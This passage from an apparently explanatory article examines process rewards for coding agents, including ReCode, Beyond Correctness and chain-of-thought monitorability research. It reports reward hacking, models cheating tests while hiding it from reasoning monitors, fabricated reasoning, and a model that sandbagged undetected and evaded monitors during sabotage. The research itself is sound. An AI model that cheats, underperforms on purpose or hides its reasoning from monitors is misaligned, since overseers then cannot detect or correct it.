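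This is also the only one of the four systems that would clearly catch the misdiagnosis. An agent that blamed decimal rounding would not have established the true cause, so its correct edit would come too early and score zero. The drawback is that the graph describes the developer's solution, so an agent that finds a different valid fix may fail to establish the items that lead to the developer's.

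### Help while the agent works

A grader can also intervene during an attempt, without training the agent. Dihan trained one on more than 15,000 actions, each with a score that combined signs of progress such as opening a relevant file, editing the right one and passing tests. At run time, the agent proposes several actions and the system runs the one the grader scores highest.

On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 57% without the grader and 51% with it. The grader reduced the number of steps from 15.2 to 12.2 but raised the cost per task from $0.029 to $0.053. The six-task difference could be chance, so the grader may not have done harm, but it gave no benefit for the extra money. Its scores were nearly useless for predicting success, averaging 0.489 on solved tasks and 0.482 on unsolved ones. Dihan concludes that actions that look good individually don't always produce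 a correct patch.

SWE-PRM (2025) had better results with written advice. During the attempt, a language model checks for common faults, such as redundant exploration, loops and failure to stop once the bug is fixed, and sends the agent feedback on them. With feedback from a proprietary model, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40.0% to 50.6%, at an added cost starting at $0.20. Advice based on a list of known faults worked better than free-form advice or direct instructions on what to do next.

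This gain is weak evidence of how well the same grader would work as a reward. The agent's weights did not change, so it could not learn what the adviser rates highly, and it would lose the benefit without the adviser. Some of the gain may also come from a strong adviser passing on its own analysis of the bug.

*SWE-TRACE* used its grader both in training and at run time. Using it to choose among proposed actions at run time raised the 30-billion-parameter model from 63.5% to 71.2%, a larger gain than the 2.4 points from using the score in training. The smaller model gained only 1.8 points. For the larger model, choosing among actions also worked slightly better than running several complete attempts in parallel, and took 37 minutes per task instead of 64.

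### Small errors, and agents that please the grader

A grader can detect faults well and still fail as a reward. Li and Shi had a model judge its own conduct while it trained on simulated customer-service tasks. In one experiment, it flagged every violation that the fixed rules flagged, and only about 6% of its flags were wrong. Training with the rules reduced violations to 0.38 per attempt, but training with the model's own judgments left them at 0.94 and produced a model that solved none of the tasks. A frozen copy of the judge did no better, so changes in the judge during training did not cause the failure. Li and Shi attribute the failure to the judge's wrong flags. Adding the same share of errors to the rules' flags would test that explanation directly.

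In simulated airline service, the grading model's judgments predicted failed attempts much better than fixed rules did. When Li and Shi used those judgments as the reward, the success rate fell to zero, while training on outcomes alone raised the average reward from 0.09 to 0.50. General rules, such as looking something up before changing it, could also fail there because they led the agent to avoid all risky calls, including necessary ones.

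Graders can often consult a reference patch for coding tasks, an advantage over customer service. But a patch shows only one way to solve the task, and grades based on other solutions have the same limitation. Sahoo and colleagues suggest using their quality scores as rewards, although an agent received a poor score when it fixed and tested a bug in an unusual way.

A grader is harder to exploit when it is used to build training examples, because the agent imitates the chosen steps and never tries different behaviour to see what raises its score. Building the examples takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once. Huang and colleagues' system grades up to five proposals at every turn, and *From Patches to Trajectories* may generate up to 40 steps for every five it keeps.

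Reinforcement learning trains an agent to do whatever raises its score. Under the *SWE-TRACE* reward, an agent that can't solve a task can still raise its score by opening the expected files, avoiding repetition and stopping within the step budget. These habits are good up to a point, but rewarding them could also teach an agent to give up early on hard bugs. *SWE-TRACE* reports higher pass rates and lower token use during training. It doesn't report whether independent reviewers would still have agreed with the grader at the end of training, a check that would help show whether the agent had only learned to look disciplined.

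## Should the agent's written reasoning be rewarded?

When the agent misdiagnosed the invoice bug, the error appeared only in its chain of thought. A developer could have a model score the chain of thought and add that score to the reward. On short programming problems, this has produced better code than rewarding test results alone. The main objection is that the agent may learn to write reasoning that merely looks sound, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

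### Training a grader on damaged reasoning

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first checked whether sound reasoning and working code go together. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write 50 solutions to each of several hundred programming problems, and had GPT-4o mini judge the reasoning. They left out solutions whose code didn't follow the reasoning.

| Reasoning | Solutions | Share that passed the tests |
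|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 11,509 | 27.2% |
| Flawed | 21,637 | 23.3% |

The difference can't plausibly be due to chance, but it is small. If these were the pass rates α and β in the earlier theorem, GRPO would give sound attempts a mean advantage of only +0.06 and flawed ones −0.03. By this judge's standard, 62% of the passing solutions had flawed reasoning. The figures pool easy and hard problems, so the difference on any single problem could be larger or smaller. If the difference is usually this small, a model learns very little about how to reason from test results alone.

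GPT-4o mini would have been too slow and expensive to judge every attempt during training, so Fan and colleagues trained a smaller reward model on pairs of better and worse reasoning, which they produced without human labels. A large model wrote a chain of thought for a problem and then rewrote it in two ways. One rewrite corrected errors, cut redundant steps and filled gaps, while the other introduced a subtle flaw, such as a false statement, an irrelevant detour or a missing step. A flawed version of the careful attempt at the invoice bug might falsely state that decimal rounding loses the cent.

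The three versions give three pairs: improved and original, original and damaged, and improved and damaged. The reward model assigns each text a score s, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-(s_{\text{better}} - s_{\text{worse}})}\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the better text scores two points higher. Using all three kinds of pair worked best.

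Fan and colleagues tested the reward model on 219 pairs of real reasoning texts. GPT-4o and two of the researchers had judged one text in each pair sound and the other flawed. The reward model preferred the sound text in 62.6% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Much larger models did little better, with GPT-4 Turbo reaching 63.7% and DeepSeek-V3 66.9%.

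### Counting the score only when the code passes

A grader that is wrong on more than a third of such pairs is easy to exploit. *ReCode* therefore counts its score only if the code passes every test:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1]\cdot R_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

The format reward is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its answer in the right places, the test reward is 1 or 0, and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a group contains three attempts at the invoice bug: the careful one, the misdiagnosis, and one that finds the true cause but makes a slip in the last line of the patch. With invented reasoning scores, the rewards would be:

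| Attempt | Tests | Reasoning score | Reward with the gate | Advantage | Reward without the gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Pass | 0.9 | 2.9 | +0.99 | 2.9 | +1.25 |
| Misdiagnosis | Pass | 0.4 | 2.4 | +0.37 | 2.4 | −0.04 |
| True cause, slip in the patch | Fail | 0.95 | 1.0 | −1.37 | 1.95 | −1.20 |

The failed attempt comes last even without the gate, because passing the tests adds as much reward as the highest possible reasoning score. The gate matters most when every attempt in a group fails. Without it, the agent could keep raising its reward by writing more impressive reasoning for code that doesn't work. But the gate also means that sound reasoning in a failed attempt gets no reward.

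Fan and colleagues saw this exploitation when they removed the gate. Within 50 training steps, the average reasoning score approached its maximum of 1.0, while the model's performance on new problems stagnated. They also tried multiplying the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, which worked better than adding the score but worse than the strict gate.

With the gate, *ReCode* raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average over four families of coding benchmarks from 50.4 to 58.5, compared with 54.9 after GRPO with tests alone. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, the *ReCode* model wrote 23.4% fewer tokens than the GRPO model. Both models solved 9.7% of the hardest problems in that collection. In one example from another benchmark, the GRPO model's code for recognising perfect squares passed the basic tests but failed stricter ones because its reasoning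 left out negative numbers, which the *ReCode* model's reasoning covered at the start.

It is unclear why such a weak grader helps. When Fan and colleagues replaced it with a reward model from the company Skywork, which had preferred the sound text in 61.6% of the same pairs, the trained model did worse over the first 500 steps. The difference of one percentage point in the graders' accuracy can hardly explain that. The *ReCode* grader may reward useful habits, such as thinking about unusual inputs, without being good at spotting false statements.

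These are short programming problems, not repository work, and the model writes one answer of at most 4,096 tokens without using tools. The grader sees only the problem and the reasoning, which is usually enough to judge the reasoning because the problem statement contains most of the relevant facts. A coding agent's false claims are mostly about existing code, so a grader would have to inspect the repository to recognise them. It would also have to distinguish the few harmful false claims from the many harmless ones that appear in successful attempts.

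### Filtering attempts by their reasoning

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a process reward model to choose which attempts to train on. The method samples more attempts than it needs, averages the step scores in each one, and uses those averages to select which to keep. GRPO then trains on the selected attempts using only the outcome reward.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, five of them correct, and training will use four. The method keeps equal numbers of correct and wrong attempts where it can, so here it keeps two of each. It picks the correct attempts with the highest process scores. One version picks the wrong attempts at random. Another picks those with the lowest process scores, so that training doesn't penalize sound reasoning that ended in a wrong answer.

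Ye and colleagues tested this only on mathematics and left coding to future work. The results are average accuracies over five benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Process score added to the reward | Filter on correct attempts | Filter on all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
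| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the score made all three models perform worse. The answers kept getting longer, and Ye and colleagues concluded that the model was writing wordy, repetitive steps to raise its average score. However, this version had no gate, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering works better than *ReCode*'s reward.

The filter is not very selective. Before training, Claude judged that 26% of the 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers contained flawed reasoning. Discarding the lower-scoring half of these answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from discarding half at random. About 18% of the remaining answers would still contain flawed reasoning. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of the filtered model's correct answers on the test problems and in 8% of the GRPO model's.

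Once the filter keeps an attempt, a higher process score earns it no extra reward, which limits the incentive to pad the reasoning. But the filter still influences how the model reasons, because among correct attempts, training reinforces only those whose reasoning the grader scores well enough to pass.

### Why anyone would leave the reasoning unscored

Developers also read the chain of thought to find out what a model is doing. When a coding agent is about to write a special case for a test, its reasoning may include that plan, and a monitor, usually another language model, can look for it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The reasoning doesn't have to fully describe how the model reached its decision. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines monitorability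 as the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned that training can make an agent's written reasoning uninformative. A model trained directly against a monitor of its reasoning can learn to keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour harder to detect in that reasoning. Their paper, *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, became the standard reference for this objection to rewarding the reasoning.

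In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on short Python tasks to pass tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They chose a version that did both well. Separate hidden tests showed that this version cheated in 86.3% of its attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating.

Grading the quality of reasoning can also teach an agent to hide misbehaviour, even if the grader isn't designed to detect it. Suppose two agents write the same special case for splitting 1,000 cents among three people, and both pass the hidden test. One writes that it is copying the numbers from the complaint, and the grader gives its reasoning 0.2. The other writes a plausible account of remainders and gets 0.9. Under *ReCode*'s formula they receive 2.2 and 2.9, so training favours the agent that hid what it was doing. The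 gate denies broken code a reasoning score, but it doesn't stop a cheat that passes the test. Ye and colleagues' filter could likewise discard the candid attempt and keep the disguised one for training.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls the disguised case implicit reward hacking, in which a plausible but fabricated chain of thought completely hides the exploit. Neither *ReCode* nor *Beyond Correctness* measured whether its training made implicit reward hacking more common. Both found that reasoning quality improved, but the same kind of fabrication could fool a judge that reads only the text.

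Other kinds of training can make reasoning less informative too. Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly, penalising length only when the answer was correct. A language model rated the completeness and readability of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning from 0 to 4. After 200 training steps, the average rating on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Several process rewards for coding agents also discourage long attempts, so they could make reasoning less informative even if they don't grade it.

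### The laboratories' practice

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they want to protect the chain of thought. Anthropic wrote in a December 2025 addition to its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) described monitorable reasoning as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. In September 2026, OpenAI called preserving monitorable reasoning "a core goal of the research program" in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

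Anthropic and OpenAI have both broken this practice by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI later found that language-model graders had been able to read the reasoning of several models during part of their training, including in 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

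OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading its models' reasoning had probably done little damage. Seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident had raised. The remaining concern is hard to rule out. If a model's reasoning revealed dangerous goals in 0.1% of the graded attempts and the model lost reward each time, it might learn to stop revealing them while its reasoning otherwise stayed informative. Those penalized attempts would make up only about 15 in a million, but frontier training runs are so large that they could still amount to more training than most experiments on the subject have used.

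The finding doesn't show that rewarding reasoning on purpose is safe, because the graders' scores in OpenAI's accident hardly depended on the reasoning. In *ReCode*, by contrast, the quality of the reasoning can change the reward of every passing attempt by up to a full point.

Some recent models have become harder to monitor anyway. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to write incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The model may well behave better, but the drop in flags is weaker evidence of that if the monitors rely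 on reasoning that has become less revealing.

Anthropic described the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of what the model then did. *Claude Fable 5*, the company's June 2026 system card, describes the reasoning of Mythos 5 as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, and says the model doesn't always write down its thoughts about being graded. These observations don't show what caused the changes.

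### Grading the actions and leaving the reasoning alone

A developer can follow the laboratories' stated practice and still use process rewards. *SWE-MILE*'s progress rewards, Li and colleagues' replays and Li and Shi's rules all work without judging the chain of thought, so none of them penalizes an agent for writing that it plans to cheat.

A language-model grader that reads a complete attempt also reads the agent's reasoning unless someone removes it, so a developer has to make sure the reasoning is hidden. Redwood Research suggests changing only the chain of thought in an attempt, then checking whether the reward changes. Inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward would almost certainly have revealed an error that affected 8% of episodes, but would have had only about a 1% chance of revealing one that affected one episode in 10,000. An earlier error in Opus 4.6's training affected fewer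 than one episode in 10,000.

GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning tends to precede a rewarded action, even if the grader never sees that reasoning. Training on outputs can also change the reasoning indirectly, an effect known as spillover. Redwood Research suspects that spillover matters more for Anthropic's models than the accidents do, because the models don't strongly separate thinking from answering and sometimes think in the answer itself. A model that learns to keep suspicious remarks out of its answers may then also leave them out of its thoughts. Redwood Research therefore warns against focusing too much on preventing direct training on the chain of thought.

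This approach also leaves the misdiagnosis uncorrected. A developer could still check the beliefs in a sample of attempts without using the results in training. That would show whether false beliefs were becoming more common and would give the agent no reason to hide them.

### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Another proposal is to reward reasoning for revealing what the agent will do, whether or not the plan is good. An agent would then lose no reward by admitting that it intends to cheat. The most direct version rewards the agent when a monitor correctly judges its behaviour, but Anwar and colleagues cite work by MacDermott and colleagues in which this brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

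Their own method needs no monitor. The model makes n attempts at the same task. For the output o of attempt i, the system asks how likely the model would have been to produce that output after its own reasoning z, compared with the average over the reasoning of all n attempts:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\Big)\right].$$

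Here x is the task and |o| is the length of the output. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the invoice bug. One patch has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from the other three attempts. The average is 0.3, so the reward for its reasoning is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98, before dividing by length. Vague remarks that would fit any patch get a reward of about zero. A sentence announcing a special case for 1,000 cents would get a high reward, because it makes a patch with that special case more likely.

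A model could also raise this reward by inventing a private code, in which harmless-looking words stand for particular outputs. Anwar and colleagues make that costly by limiting how far training can change the outputs that follow from a given chain of thought. They tried the method on the Python model that had learned to cheat and hide it, using no test results or monitor scores during this training:

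| Version of the model | Cheating | Correct solutions | Cheating caught by the monitor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Rewarded for informative reasoning, without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Rewarded for informative reasoning, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. Most of the drop came from less cheating rather than better detection. Anwar and colleagues found that the model had shifted towards reasoning that it could already turn into correct code. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

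The method also helped with models that had not been trained to hide anything. Training on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, raised a small monitor's balanced accuracy at telling safe from unsafe behaviour from 60.5% to 70.2%. In some other tests, the reasoning became about twice as long. The experiments did not include agents that work in repositories or test whether the gains last through further training.

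*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a language model as the judge in one of its training methods, so its models could learn to get high scores from that judge. It therefore measures the results with three other monitors. A developer who rewarded a coding agent's reasoning would also need to check the outcome with different models from the one that gives the reward.

Like Yu and colleagues' measures, a reward for informative reasoning doesn't test whether the reasoning is true, so the agent that blamed decimal rounding would still score well. To lower that agent's reward, a grader would have to compare its explanation with the code. The agent could avoid the penalty by understanding the bug, or by no longer writing down what it believes.
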